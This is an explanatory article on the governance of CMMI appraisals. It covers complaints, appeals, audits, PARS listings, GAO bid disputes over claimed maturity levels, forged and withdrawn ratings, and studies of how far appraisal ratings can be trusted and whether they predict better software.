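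The Institute's policy is to treat decertification as a last resort and to try to help people recover from mistakes. That is sensible for honest errors, which are probably common in a model with 31 practice areas. It makes less sense for a lead appraiser who sells ratings, but the policy allows the Institute to skip the milder steps when remedial work isn't appropriate.

A rejected appraisal can hurt the client more than the lead appraiser. The firm has paid for the appraisal and spent weeks preparing for it, but receives no CMMI level, and the Institute does not refund its usage fees. The lead appraiser has to explain the reason for the rejection to the sponsor, even when that reason is the lead appraiser's own conduct. If the firm misrepresented itself, the Institute can also refuse to recognize any further attempts.

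### Complaints

Anyone can file a complaint, including a competitor that lost a contract or an employee who saw colleagues forge meeting minutes. PQ003, the complaints and appeals policy in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Quality* (2025) series, covers complaints against partners, lead appraisers, instructors, interpreters, sponsors and others who work under a CMMI agreement, but not complaints against the Institute's employees.

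People can complain anonymously, although the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Complaint Intake Form* requires an email address. An employee could use a new address that does not contain their name. However, the Institute may dismiss an anonymous complaint that contains too little information, and the form asks for witnesses, dates and evidence. In a firm of 40 people, an employee who supplies all of that may be easy to identify, even if the Institute uses its right to withhold the complainant's name from the accused.

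The Institute first decides whether the complaint has merit. To qualify, the complaint must concern a violation of the model, the method, a policy or ethical standards, be more than trivial, and contain enough reliable information to investigate. The Institute has 15 days from receiving a complaint to decide on its merit, but is supposed to base that decision on a preliminary investigation that can take 21 days.

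If the complaint has merit, the Institute investigates. It can do so without telling the accused if it thinks a warning would harm the investigation. The accused later gets a draft of the findings and has 30 days to respond. The Institute then has 30 days to revise its report and another 30 to announce any penalty. The accused must meet the deadlines, but a late decision by the Institute is still valid.

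Language may be an obstacle to filing complaints. In July 2026 the CMMI Institute's list of policies offered Chinese editions of the audit and corrective action policies, but only an English edition of the complaints policy. Most appraised units are in China, and junior developers there are among the people most likely to know that a document is fake. People who have trouble with English can ask for more time or other help, but they first have to find out that the procedure exists.

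### Appeals

Lead appraisers and partners can appeal only on three grounds:

- The penalty was too severe, or there were extenuating circumstances such as a serious illness.
- The Institute got an important fact wrong, or misinterpreted the model, the method or a policy.
- The auditor did not follow the audit process.

The third ground for appeal mentions only auditors who work for the Institute as contractors, so on a plain reading an appraiser can't use it if the auditor was an Institute employee. An appeal also requires a penalty of at least probation, so nobody can appeal a warning, even though one can count as an earlier violation when the Institute scores the next case. It isn't clear whether a client could appeal the rejection of its appraisal if the lead appraiser received only a warning.

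Each case allows only one appeal, which must reach the Institute within 45 days of the decision. An employee who had no part in the original decision handles the appeal first and can reduce a penalty or correct a faulty audit process. Disputes about facts or interpretation, and appeals that this employee would reject, go to a committee of executives and lawyers and then to an appeals panel.

The appeals panel has five members. The Institute appoints three, including the chair, and the CMMI community elects two. At least one elected member must be present for a vote, but the two elected members can't overturn a decision without an appointee's vote. A tie leaves the original decision in place. Only people facing decertification can get a hearing, and only if the panel chooses to hold one. If the appellant wins, the Institute's chief executive can overrule the panel if the committee of executives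 and lawyers refers the case.

Even so, the appeals process is an improvement. The corrective action policy dates from March 2016 and the appeals policy from March 2023, so for seven years lead appraisers could apparently lose their livelihood without a formal right of appeal. According to its *Appeals* page, the CMMI Institute introduced the process after hearing from its partners.

### How the system grew

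Much of today's system dates from 2006, as does the high-maturity certificate. In slides from that November, Hayes listed the auditing of every SCAMPI appraisal as part of the SEI's quality program. The audits were mostly reviews of records, which the SEI checked first for completeness and then for compliance with the rules. The SEI also ran an ethics hotline, looked for unusual trends and concentrated on appraisals that posed the greatest risk to those who relied on them.

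From version 1.2 of the model on, a company could not publicize its new level or use it in a formal proposal until the SEI had reviewed and accepted the result. Previously, it could announce the level as soon as the appraisal team had finished.

A year later the SEI promised to decide within 30 days of receiving a complete record, the same period as today. It had also tried visiting organizations after their appraisals, which Hayes described as very challenging. He didn't explain why, but by then the appraisal team has gone home and the staff are back at their normal work. The SEI decided to audit appraisals while they were under way, some at random and others in response to particular events. It budgeted for more on-site audits and began hiring senior staff for the program.

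The stated purpose of audits has changed since 2007, when Hayes wrote that the goal of the new audits was to assure good practice and "not to mentor, per se". The Institute's 2025 policy describes the goal as mentoring and direct improvement, although it also lists investigating complaints as a reason for audits. Lead appraisers may be more open with a mentor, and Hayes reported that they had thanked the SEI for earlier audits of that kind. But mentoring only helps lead appraisers who want to follow the rules, and one who knowingly accepts forged documents already understands them.

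The SEI's stricter approach also had critics. Wilson (2009) wrote in *Publicly Reported Data Begging for Analysis* that the SEI began auditing high-maturity appraisals in 2008 without clearly stating its criteria. Wilson, an engineering director at the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, reported that some companies settled for level 3 until they could predict whether the expense of a higher level would pay off. The SEI published the criteria in December 2008.

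Wilson pointed out that level 5 had fallen from 29 percent of valid appraisals in July 2005 to less than 5.6 percent in November 2009. The number of level 5 ratings was slightly higher in 2009 than in 2005. Their share fell mainly because level 3 grew so quickly, helped by a stipend that the Chinese government began to offer for it in 2007.

His figures for new appraisals are more informative. From 2007 on, the rate of high-maturity appraisals fell from 11 percent to 6.5 percent and then 5.1 percent. The drop is still hard to interpret, because ratings had also begun to expire after three years and companies weren't sure what the Defense Department thought of high maturity. If the audits contributed, they may have deterred companies that didn't deserve the level, or deserving companies that didn't want to be judged by unknown rules. Wilson's company was subject to these audits, so he had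 reason to emphasize the second explanation.

### Independence and missing numbers

The appraisal auditors belong to the profession they audit. This is hard to avoid, because somebody who has never led an appraisal would struggle to recognize a bad one, and few people are qualified at levels 4 and 5. But a contractor who audits a lead appraiser this year may compete with her for clients next year, which could make him too harsh, or be audited by her, which could make him too lenient. The Code's conflict-of-interest rules apply to auditors as certificate holders, but the audit guide has no separate conflict check like the one for observers of new candidates. A second expert reads every appraisal audit report, which helps if that person has no stake in the case.

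The Institute has its own conflict of interest. It earns fees from the appraisals it polices, pays for most audits and decides the outcome at its sole discretion. It keeps the usage fee when it rejects an appraisal, so a rejection doesn't immediately cost it money. The more serious risk is that strict enforcement drives away partners and clients who would have paid fees for years. Those losses would come much sooner than any damage from buyers losing trust in the ratings.

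The CMMI Institute publishes very few results that outsiders could use to judge the system. It shares lessons from audits at conferences and in its advice to lead appraisers, always without names. Its quality page shows the average review time, with weekly updates for partners, but not the number of audits, rejected appraisals or decertified lead appraisers. There seem to be no public figures for these elsewhere.

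Outsiders cannot tell how well audits deter misconduct without knowing how many are done. Suppose a lead appraiser leads ten appraisals a year. If the Institute audits 1 percent of appraisals at random, she has a 26 percent chance of at least one audit during a three-year certificate. If it audits 5 percent, the chance is 79 percent, which might deter a dishonest lead appraiser who would accept the lower risk.

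The results of random audits would be even more useful, provided that the Institute reported them separately from the results of audits prompted by a complaint or a suspicious record. If 10 out of 100 randomly chosen appraisals failed, the failure rate among all appraisals would probably be between 5 and 18 percent. The same result from audits of suspicious cases would be almost no help in estimating the failure rate among ordinary ones. The Institute would have to choose appraisals at random, without adjusting for schedules or auditors' availability, and audit them thoroughly enough to find a wrong level. It could publish the figures once a year without identifying any client or lead appraiser.

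## Published results, false claims and withdrawn ratings

PARS, the public website where buyers can look up maturity levels, lists only current ratings that the supplier agreed to publish. A supplier that lost its rating last month therefore looks the same there as one that never had a rating or one that keeps its rating private.

### The disclosure statement

Every benchmark or sustainment appraisal produces an appraisal disclosure statement, the official record of what the team examined and what level it gave. Under PA006, the CMMI Institute's publication policy since January 2026, the statement consists of three authorizations in the Institute's online system:

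1. The lead appraiser affirms that the information is accurate and that the appraisal fully followed the method.
2. The sponsor affirms the scope, the accuracy of the statement and how long the rating is valid, and agrees to keep the appraisal records.
3. Both can choose whether the Institute may publish the result on PARS and announce it on social media.

The first two authorizations make it hard for either person to claim later that they misunderstood the scope. The policy doesn't cover what happens if the two people disagree about publication.

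The reforms of 2006 made the statement much more informative. According to the Software Engineering Institute's *SCAMPI Version 1.2 Updates* (2006), it now had to list the projects the team included, the projects it left out, and the percentage of the organization that the sample represented. It also included the extra details about statistical management at levels 4 and 5. Hayes warned lead appraisers in 2007 that their entries would appear on the statement and on PARS exactly as typed. The SEI would return a record if an entry said "see the appraisal plan" instead of giving an answer. The MDD now governs the statement's contents, so some details may have changed.

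With version 1.2, the SEI also began limiting new ratings to three years from the date of the statement. Before that, maturity levels did not expire, which Defense AT&L noted among the sponsors' complaints. Ratings under version 1.1 ended on 31 August 2007 or three years after the appraisal, whichever was later, so a firm appraised in 2003 had to be appraised again or give up its level.

### What PARS shows

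The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Stewardship* calls PARS the definitive place to confirm that a rating is genuine and current. The Institute updates the site daily and removes each listing when the rating expires. A buyer can therefore take a listing to mean that the Institute accepted the appraisal and that the rating is still valid, although a later audit is still possible.

Most rated appraisals are listed on the site, but some never were, and others may have been removed early. Under PA006, the partner that delivered an appraisal can ask the Institute to remove the result for any length of time. The partner can later ask for the listing to be restored, but after that the Institute refuses any further request to remove it. The Institute can also keep or remove any listing at its discretion.

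An earlier edition of the policy, which the CMMI Institute issued in February 2024, was much stricter. A published result stayed up unless the Institute removed it "for quality reasons", so a buyer who saw that a listing had disappeared a year before its expiry date had good reason to suspect a problem. Under the current policy, the partner may have asked for the removal.

The new policy doesn't explain the change. Some suppliers have good reasons for privacy, such as having begun secret work for a government. But the policy requires the partner to make the request and doesn't mention the sponsor's consent. On a plain reading, a partner in a dispute over fees could ask the Institute to hide its client's rating, although the Institute could refuse.

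Firms that publish their results also receive an appraisal mark, which is a logo with the maturity level, expiry date and a reference number. PA003, the CMMI Institute's agreement with sponsors, requires a firm that posts its result online to display the mark with a link to PARS. The linked mark is better than a certificate because a reader can check it in seconds.

### Why one unit's level says little about another

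The CMMI Institute advises buyers to request three documents: the disclosure statement, which gives the appraisal's scope; the final findings, which give the strengths and weaknesses behind the level; and the performance report, which adds performance results. A bidder can supply all three because PA003 leaves the distribution of appraisal results to the sponsor. But the confidentiality rules forbid the appraisal team to reveal which project a finding came from, so the buyer may learn that a unit is weak at managing suppliers but not whether the weakness was in the project most like the buyer's own.

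The scope matters because a company can have one excellent division and several disorganized ones. For example, a certificate from the partner firm ProcessWorks (2017) gives level 3 to the Platform Integration Division of L3 Technologies, a defense contractor. It does not cover the company's other divisions, which may have had different managers and procedures.

Even within one unit, the rated work may differ from the work a buyer needs. *Can I Update My Appraisal Results After Submission to the SEI?* (2008), a post on a lead appraiser's blog, describes a client that bid for a contract requiring level 3 in one type of product development. Its appraisal had covered another type, so the buyer marked the client down. The client asked whether it could change the project descriptions in its disclosure statement. The lead appraiser replied that nobody could change the statement after both parties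 had signed and submitted it.

The CMMI Institute treats a result as a snapshot of the unit at the time of the appraisal. For years it refused all changes to published results, but its *Request for an Organization Name Change* now allows a new name if the original unit is still intact. The lead appraiser and the sponsor must both sign the request and provide government documents that confirm the change. A firm can't use this procedure to extend its rating to a business it has bought.

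### Bid disputes

American federal contracts are a good source of disputes about claimed CMMI levels, because a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which publishes its decisions. Two recent cases concerned whose level counts and when a bidder must have it.

The first began when the Air Force sought bids for cybersecurity services and asked for proof of level 3 for the "prime contractor". One bidder, EmeSec, had no level, so it submitted the certificate of its parent company, DecisionPoint, and a letter promising the parent's support. EmeSec won the contract in December 2023. A competitor, Centuria, protested, and a GAO attorney warned that the letter didn't clearly show how the parent's resources would be available. The Air Force reopened the competition, asked ISACA how CMMI ratings work, and concluded that DecisionPoint's level didn't cover the people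 and assets that would do the work. In July 2024 it awarded the contract to Centuria for about $83 million.

DecisionPoint then protested and won. EmeSec had merged into it before the bids were due, and a later agreement with the government recognized DecisionPoint as its successor from 1 January 2023. GAO ruled in *DecisionPoint Corporation- f/k/a Emesec Inc* (2024) that this made DecisionPoint the prime contractor, and DecisionPoint had a level 3 rating and had included proof of it in the bid. GAO recommended that the Air Force reevaluate the bid and analyze how the merger affected DecisionPoint's plan for the work.

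The Air Force correctly understood that a CMMI appraisal of one part of a company doesn't cover staff who join it later. But its call for bids referred to a legal entity, and the GAO applied that wording. The decision did not establish that EmeSec's former staff worked at level 3. A buyer that wants assurance about the staff doing the work should require a rating that covers their unit, and ask for the disclosure statement as proof.

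The other dispute concerned a call center for a student visa program run by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE first required only level 1, then raised the requirement to level 3 on 7 January 2022, with bids due on 19 January. Of the 38 firms that had registered for the competition, only 14 had said they were at level 3. Insight Technology Solutions objected to both the level and the deadline.

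In *Insight Technology Solutions, Inc* (2022), GAO allowed ICE to require a CMMI level 3 rating but not to demand it with the bid. ICE had argued that the work was constantly changing and that level 3 firms were better at finding and fixing problems in their processes. Insight didn't seriously dispute this, so GAO did not need to examine whether it was true. But nothing in the contract made the rating relevant before the work began. ICE worried that waiting would leave it "at the mercy of a certification process", but GAO did not accept this as a reason to demand the rating with the bid. GAO recommended that ICE accept proof at the time of award or when performance started.

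The GAO distinguished an earlier case about computer hardware suppliers, which involved a risk that call center work does not. The equipment in that case might already have been moving through a bidder's supply chain before the award, so the agency had reason to require a certification from the start.

The decision helps firms whose appraisals are still under way, although under PA003 they cannot use a result in a bid until the Institute accepts it. Such a firm can enter a competition that requires level 3 only at award, but must say that it expects to reach that level. If the Institute then audits the appraisal, the firm may miss the award.

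Neither dispute involved a false rating. Both bidders and agencies argued about what a rating meant under the terms of a particular contract.

### Forged certificates

A bidder's claim to a CMMI level can be invalid because someone forged the certificate, the rating expired, or the Institute rejected the appraisal or later withdrew a rating it had accepted.

*False CMMI Certification*, a CMMI Institute notice listed with a release date of July 2025, says the Institute often hears of false certificates, frequently from people checking bids. Most of the certificates come from companies with no CMMI credentials. The notice names four of these companies: Quality System Assessments International, Vintage Certifications, UKCert Certification and Inspection, and Regal Register (UK). Some customers of such companies may believe they have bought a real rating.

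In other cases, the appraised organization or someone acting for it altered a certificate that a lead appraiser had given to another client. The lead appraisers and partners named on these forgeries knew nothing about them. More rarely, a lead appraiser or partner awarded levels to companies that nobody had appraised. The Institute ended the certifications and partner agreements of those responsible, but the notice gives no names, dates or numbers.

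The Institute doesn't issue certificates to appraised organizations, so any certificate that lists the Institute as its issuer is false. Partners may issue their own, although the Institute advises against it because they are easy to misuse. Even the Air Force and the GAO got this wrong in the DecisionPoint case, where both described ISACA as the body that issues CMMI certificates.

A partner certificate proves little by itself, because a forger can copy the layout, the lead appraiser's name and the certificate number from a real one on a company's website. The buyer should compare the unit's name, the level and the dates with the PARS entry, and write to the Institute if they don't match.

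### Expired and rejected ratings

According to the CMMI Institute's *Appraisals*, a rating ends on its expiry date unless the Institute has accepted a sustainment appraisal by then. The standard review can take 30 days and an audit longer, so a firm that finishes its sustainment appraisal a week before the expiry date may lose its rating.

Under version 1.3 of the model, a rating earned through an action plan reappraisal expired three years after the team presented the findings of the original appraisal, according to Ask the CMMI Appraiser (2015). A firm that took the full four months to fix its problems and then waited another month for the reappraisal had about two years and seven months left on its rating.

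Some old certificates don't show when a rating expires. The Turkish defense contractor STM (2019) published a certificate showing that its level 3 rating was valid from 27 June 2019 until 27 June 2022. The ProcessWorks certificate for L3's division has only one date, 25 January 2017, so a reader has to know that ratings last three years to work out that this one would have lapsed around January 2020.

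A rejected appraisal never produces a valid rating, even if the team has already congratulated the firm. The Institute can reject an appraisal because of the lead appraiser's mistakes or misconduct, but also for reasons outside the appraisal. Under PA003, it won't accept a result if the partner has no written contract with the appraised organization, or if the partner's license isn't active when the partner submits the result. A client could therefore prepare honestly and pass, but get no valid rating because its partner's license had lapsed.

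The client has little recourse against the Institute. By signing PA003, the sponsor accepts the Institute's decisions about appraisals as final and agrees that the Institute isn't liable for lost opportunities, including those caused by audits and delays. The agreement caps any remaining liability at $100. A firm that loses a $10 million contract after a wrongful rejection would have to seek compensation from its partner, so their contract should state who pays if the Institute rejects the result.

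### Withdrawal after acceptance

The Institute can also withdraw a rating months or years after accepting it. PA003 allows it to invalidate an appraisal if the results indicate that someone broke the rules of the model, the method or a policy. The firm must stop using its appraisal mark as soon as the Institute tells it to in writing. Under another CMMI Institute policy, on registration and feedback forms, violations can lead to the removal of published results. So filling in another team member's form may put a rating at risk, as may faking evidence.

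These rules give the Institute wide discretion. PA003 doesn't specify how serious a violation must be, or how long after acceptance the Institute can act. It also doesn't require anyone to notify buyers who have already relied on the rating.

Older plans for a cheaper appraisal had much clearer rules on revocation. *SCAMPI Maintenance Appraisals (SCAMPI M)* (Campo, 2012) presented a design by a defense industry working group that wanted to spare companies a full appraisal every three years. A maintenance appraisal would cost at most 25 to 30 percent as much as a full one and extend the rating by two years, with no more than five years between full appraisals.

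The team could have as few as two people, but both had to come from outside the unit, and each needed experience of at least two full appraisals. They would work in two stages:

1. Examine documents that provide evidence on many practices at once, such as plans, schedules and financial reports, and note where problems seemed likely.
2. Investigate those areas in depth, together with others chosen at random. The sample had to include at least a third of the goals and general practices in scope, and at least two goals picked at random.

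If the unit satisfied everything in the sample, it kept its level for two more years. If it failed one goal, it either lost the rating or had four months to correct the problem and have the team examine it again. If it didn't finish in that time, the rating was revoked, even if the original three years weren't over. If the rating's normal expiry date came first, the rating expired then.

This rule is reasonable, because a failed goal is good reason to doubt the level the unit still advertises. But it also gives a worried sponsor a reason to avoid the check. A unit with a year left on its rating could keep the level for that year by doing nothing, or risk losing it at once by ordering a maintenance appraisal. The design would have worked better if the checks had been compulsory.

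The working group planned a release for early 2013. Today's sustainment appraisal has the same two-year extension and minimum team size, but allows about nine years between full appraisals instead of five. The Institute's public description doesn't cover whether failing a sustainment appraisal ends an unexpired rating.

### What a missing listing means

The Institute appears to publish no register of withdrawn ratings or decertified lead appraisers. Named cases are hard to find in English-language sources, and the two GAO decisions don't provide any. Court and tender records in other countries, especially China, may contain some.

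A buyer who can't find a supplier on PARS is therefore left with several possibilities:

| Why there is no listing | Does the supplier have a valid rating? |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever appraised it | No |
| The Institute is still reviewing the appraisal | Not yet |
| The Institute rejected the appraisal | No |
| The supplier chose not to publish | Yes |
| The partner asked for the listing's removal | Yes |
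| The rating expired | No |
| The Institute withdrew the rating | No |

A supplier can resolve much of this by producing its disclosure statement, although a dishonest supplier could also forge that. The Institute's staff check suspicious certificates against PARS and their own records, and tell the person asking when a claim is false. It is less clear whether they would confirm a genuine rating that a supplier had kept private, since the stewardship statement warns that the Institute "cannot support claims" to appraisals missing from PARS. A buyer can avoid the problem by requiring a current PARS listing, but this excludes suppliers with a good reason for keeping their ratings private.

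A lead appraiser's past is even harder to check. Appraisers disappear from the partner directory whether they have been suspended or have retired. Under its complaints policy, the CMMI Institute can confirm that a case exists when someone asks, which may help a buyer who is already suspicious. The buyer still wouldn't know which other clients the appraiser had rated, or whether the Institute had rechecked those ratings.

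### Confidentiality or disclosure

There are good reasons for secrecy. Appraisals depend on employees talking openly about problems at work, and they will say less if their words might end up in a public notice about their employer. A firm that did everything right can also lose its rating because the lead appraiser used an unqualified team member, and competitors would still use the notice against it. Publishing accusations before an appeal could ruin a lead appraiser who later wins. Because appraisals are voluntary, the fear of public failure might keep away the firms that would learn most from one.

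Most of these reasons apply to the details of a case and to accusations that the Institute hasn't yet settled. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the fact that a published rating is no longer valid. The firm has already publicly claimed the level, and some buyers may have chosen it for that reason. If the Institute quietly removes the listing, those buyers go on relying on a rating that the Institute no longer supports. Honest firms and lead appraisers also lose, because buyers can't tell them apart from the others. Hayes made a similar point to lead appraisers in 2007, when he defended the new reporting rules by arguing that transparency helps people acting in good faith the most.

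The Institute could publish a short entry for each withdrawn rating after the time for appeals had passed, giving the unit's name, the date, and whether the fault lay with the client, the lead appraiser or the paperwork. It could list permanently decertified lead appraisers in the same way. Neither list would need to reveal what anyone said in an interview. When a listing was removed at a partner's request, the Institute could add a line stating that the rating was still valid but private, so that buyers could distinguish it from a withdrawn one. A supplier whose work was too secret even for that line could ask for an exception.

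## How far the ratings can be trusted

A buyer who relies on a maturity level assumes that another competent team would have given the unit the same level (reliability) and that units with higher levels do better work, with fewer defects or missed deadlines (validity). Ratings can be reliable without being valid. Every team might agree on how tidy a firm's plans are, even if tidy plans made no difference to its software. But a level that depends heavily on who assigned it can't predict much about the quality of a unit's work.

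### The Defense Department's review

Some of the sharpest criticism of CMMI ratings came from the Defense Department, one of the model's sponsors. In September 2005, officials and contractors met to list the problems. A government team checked and extended the list in the spring of 2006. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which monitors suppliers for the department, then collected data and found mismatches between the levels suppliers claimed and how their programs performed.

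Defense AT&L published the resulting ten complaints in 2007, along with the changes in version 1.2 of CMMI. They match up roughly as follows:

| Complaint | Change in version 1.2 |
|---|---|
| Suppliers worked below their appraised level | The SEI had to accept a result before a supplier could use it in a proposal |
| A rating lasted for life | Ratings expired after three years |
| Suppliers didn't always use their appraised processes on new projects | The model required standard processes from the start of a project |
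| Suppliers applied their processes unevenly after winning a contract | The model required projects to adopt process changes throughout their life |
| Samples didn't cover the rated unit properly | Lead appraisers had to disclose the sample and answer for how representative it was |
| The quality and training of appraisers raised doubts about ratings | Updated training, and lead appraisers from outside the sponsoring organization |
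| People understood high-maturity practices differently | Special training and a certificate for high-maturity appraisers |
| CMMI documents didn't define high maturity | Lead appraisers had to check that the chosen processes served business goals |
| Disclosure statements were too vague to help buyers | Statements had to list the projects and units covered |
| Buyers had too little training | A guidebook for buyers, with an online course to follow |

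The first complaint matters most to a buyer, and it could have two causes. The rating may have been wrong, or it may have been right about the sampled projects, but the supplier then staffed the new contract with people who ignored the firm's standard process. Better sampling and better appraisers help with wrong ratings but do little about a supplier that drops its processes after winning, because the appraisal has usually ended long before the contract starts. Under version 1.2, projects were supposed to follow the standard process from the first day, but no appraiser would normally check until the next appraisal, up to three years later.

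The 2007 article said that the integrity of the model and of appraisals had "been significantly improved". It gave no data, and could hardly have had any, since version 1.1 was still in use until that August. The natural test would have been to repeat the contract agency's data collection a few years later, but the article's plans for the rest of 2007 were to streamline the model and the appraisal method.

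Later events provide evidence only about individual reforms. The SEI replaced the new sampling rule in 2011, and high-maturity appraisals became rarer after 2007. The department's main complaint was that suppliers' performance did not match their levels, and neither fact shows whether that changed.

### Measuring agreement

The complaints about appraisers raise a question that researchers can test directly: how often do two assessors give the same practice the same grade?

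A simple count of agreements can mislead because assessors will agree on some ratings by chance. Suppose two assessors each grade 100 practices, rating 90 "fully implemented" and ten lower. If each picked the ten at random, they would still agree on about 82 practices, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Two assessors who agreed on 90 practices would therefore agree on only about eight more than expected by chance.

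Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As El Emam (1998), in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, explains, it takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the two assessors, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a widely used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, though the statisticians who proposed the scale conceded that its boundaries were arbitrary.

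When nearly all the grades are the same, one or two disagreements can pull kappa down sharply. Park and Jung (2003) tried a different statistic in *Evaluating interrater agreement with intraclass correlation coefficient in SPICE-based software process assessment* because kappa has problems in some situations. Kappa is safest to read alongside the plain percentage of agreement.

### Agreement between assessors in the SPICE trials

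Most of the evidence on software assessors comes from the SPICE trials, an international project in the 1990s that tested a draft of ISO/IEC 15504, a standard for process assessment. SPICE drew heavily on existing assessment methods. Its assessors graded practices as fully, largely, partially or not adequate, much as CMMI teams do.

In *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes* (1996), El Emam, Briand and Smith studied an assessment at a British aircraft manufacturer. The software ran test rigs for aircraft electronics, so errors could be serious. Two assessors, one from the company and one from outside, examined each of 15 processes. They attended the same interviews, took their own notes and wrote down their grades before discussing them.

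The pairs agreed perfectly on four processes. Six failed the researchers' test, which required good statistical evidence that kappa was above 0.4. One of the six failed mainly because nearly all its grades were identical. The results varied enormously:

| Process | Same grade | Kappa | Same side of the line between "largely" and "partially" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration management | 93% | 0.92 | 100% |
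| Peer reviews | 74% | 0.50 | 96% |
| Quality assurance | 52% | 0.28 | 72% |
| Defining the standard process | 50% | 0.37 | 71% |
| Maintenance | 16% | −0.13 | 55% |

The last column is the most relevant to CMMI, because a practice rated below "largely" can keep a unit from achieving its level. The assessors agreed completely on whether practices met that threshold in seven of the 15 processes, and agreed on 88 to 96 percent of practices in another five. In the remaining three, they disagreed about more than a quarter of the practices.

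In those three, one assessor also graded consistently lower than the other. For maintenance, the lower grades came from the insider, the company's chief systems designer. In the other two, one outsider graded lower than the insiders. An insider on quality assurance defended the higher grades by citing knowledge of the company, including things the interviewees hadn't mentioned. Insiders are therefore not always lenient, although leniency is the more obvious danger, and CMMI's rule on outside lead appraisers guards against it.

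El Emam later pooled four such studies, including this one, which covered 19 projects in seven European organizations. The median kappa across 70 assessed processes was 0.62, with a quarter of the values below 0.44 and a quarter above 0.78. He left out one extreme value from the aircraft company, which he traced to a single assessor's bias. Leaving it out is reasonable when describing typical assessments, but it removes the kind of assessor a buyer worries about.

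Assessors agreed more closely when they used a newer draft of the standard. Simon, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments*, compared two outside assessors who graded 40 processes at the French drug company Sanofi. Weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between neighboring grades as less serious, ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 for the five attributes they graded and was 0.70 for the processes' capability levels. The same two people did all the grading, so the result may reflect that pair more than assessors in general. A company in Sanofi's parent group that wanted to promote process assessment funded the work. *Evaluating the interrater agreement of process capability rating* (1997) also reported generally high agreement in the trials, except on one practice.

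Together, these results are respectable for a method that relies on judgment, but they are less reassuring for a maturity level, which one weak practice can block. Suppose one team passes all 100 practices that a unit needs, and a second team would fail each of them 1 percent of the time. If those disagreements are independent, the second team has about a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of also passing all 100.

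The true figure should be higher, because real disagreements are not independent and most would probably cluster in a few weak areas. A full CMMI appraisal also has a team of at least four, and El Emam expected larger teams to be more consistent than the single assessors in his data. The calculation still shows why good agreement on practices doesn't guarantee good agreement on levels.

### Repeating a whole appraisal

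In the SPICE studies, both assessors saw the same documents and heard the same answers. El Emam points out that this tests the reliability of ratings rather than of whole assessments, because two separate teams would ask different questions and follow up different hints. His reasons for not sending in a second team are that interviewees might learn from the first round which answers to give, and that the extra interviews would cost a lot.

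Much of the trouble may start with collecting evidence. O'Connell and Saiedian (2000), in *Can you trust software capability evaluations?*, examined the evaluations that the Defense Department used to judge suppliers under CMMI's predecessor, the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). They described contractors who were deliberately vague or overwhelmed evaluators with detail, offered unsuitable sample projects, and coached their staff. A study of whether assessors agree when given the same evidence would miss these problems, because two honest assessors who listen to the same coached developer will probably give the same wrong grade.

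Apparently, no one has published a case in which a second, independent team repeated a full CMMI appraisal. In 1996, El Emam and his co-authors knew of no systematic study of agreement between software process assessors outside the SPICE trials. Confidence that two CMMI teams would reach the same level therefore rests on comparison with a similar method from the 1990s and on practitioners' experience.

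Some changes since then make the ratings easier to trust, and others make them harder to trust. Random sampling takes the choice of projects away from the sponsor, and two teams could share one sample. But a typical appraisal now takes place in China, sometimes through an interpreter, while the SPICE studies that measured agreement took place in Europe.

### Do higher levels go with better software?

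Researchers have studied validity more than reliability. Most of the good studies concern the CMM, which had the same five levels.

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, analyzed 30 software products from one large IT firm. Products made at higher maturity had fewer defects. The disciplined processes took extra effort, but having less to fix saved more, so total effort and development time fell.

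*Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (Agrawal and Chari, 2007) cites a finding that a 1 percent rise in maturity went with a 1.589 percent rise in quality, measured as the inverse of the number of defects per line of code in final testing. Moving from level 2 to level 3 is a 50 percent rise on this scale, so quality would be about 1.9 times as high (1.5 to the power of 1.589) and defects per line would fall by nearly half. This calculation treats level 3 as exactly one and a half times as mature as level 2, which is only a statistical convenience.

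Fewer defects might not help much if only the trivial ones disappear. A long quality program at Hewlett-Packard cut the defect rate by a factor of six, but cut critical and serious defects only by a factor of 2.5. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) recount that case in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* and looked for the same pattern in a much larger body of data. Their records covered 7,545 defects from a 7.7-million-line inventory system that one company built over 20 years, as the company rose from level 1 to level 5.

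They found that severe defects became a smaller share of the total as maturity rose, the opposite of Hewlett-Packard's result. Among defects found during development, the estimated severe share fell from 69 percent at level 1 to 44 percent at level 5 in large projects, from 66 to 45 percent in complex projects, and only from 61 to 60 percent in simple ones. Good processes also helped less during development when the customer's requirements were unclear. Among defects that users found after delivery, the severe share was roughly 14 percentage points lower with each extra level, for a project of average size and complexity.

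This is probably the best single study of the question, since it follows one company and one system, and the customer audited the data. But the company also had 20 years to learn its customer's business and acquire better tools, and the statistical model has no term for time. The company's fall from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year helps a little to separate the effect of the level from the effect of time, because the share of defects that were severe was generally higher at lower levels. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter also checked team experience and turnover, and neither explained the result.

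The ratings in this study were also unusual because assessors from other divisions, the customer's staff and auditors judged the company's maturity while the customer watched closely. The findings therefore support the idea that mature processes reduce severe defects, but they are weaker evidence about a maturity level awarded by a partner that the supplier picked and paid.

Other results are mixed. A Motorola unit that rose from level 2 to level 5 cut its defects from 890 to 126 per million standardized lines of code, according to figures that Agrawal and Chari cite. They also cite a study that found no significant link between process improvement and development cost. Their own study covered 37 projects from four level 5 organizations. Software size was the only factor they tested that significantly affected all three of effort, development time and defects. Their formulas predicted effort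 and time to within about 12 percent, but their defect predictions were off by about 49 percent. The effort and time results fit the claim that mature organizations are predictable, but the sample had no lower-level projects for comparison, and the researchers chose the four organizations for convenience.

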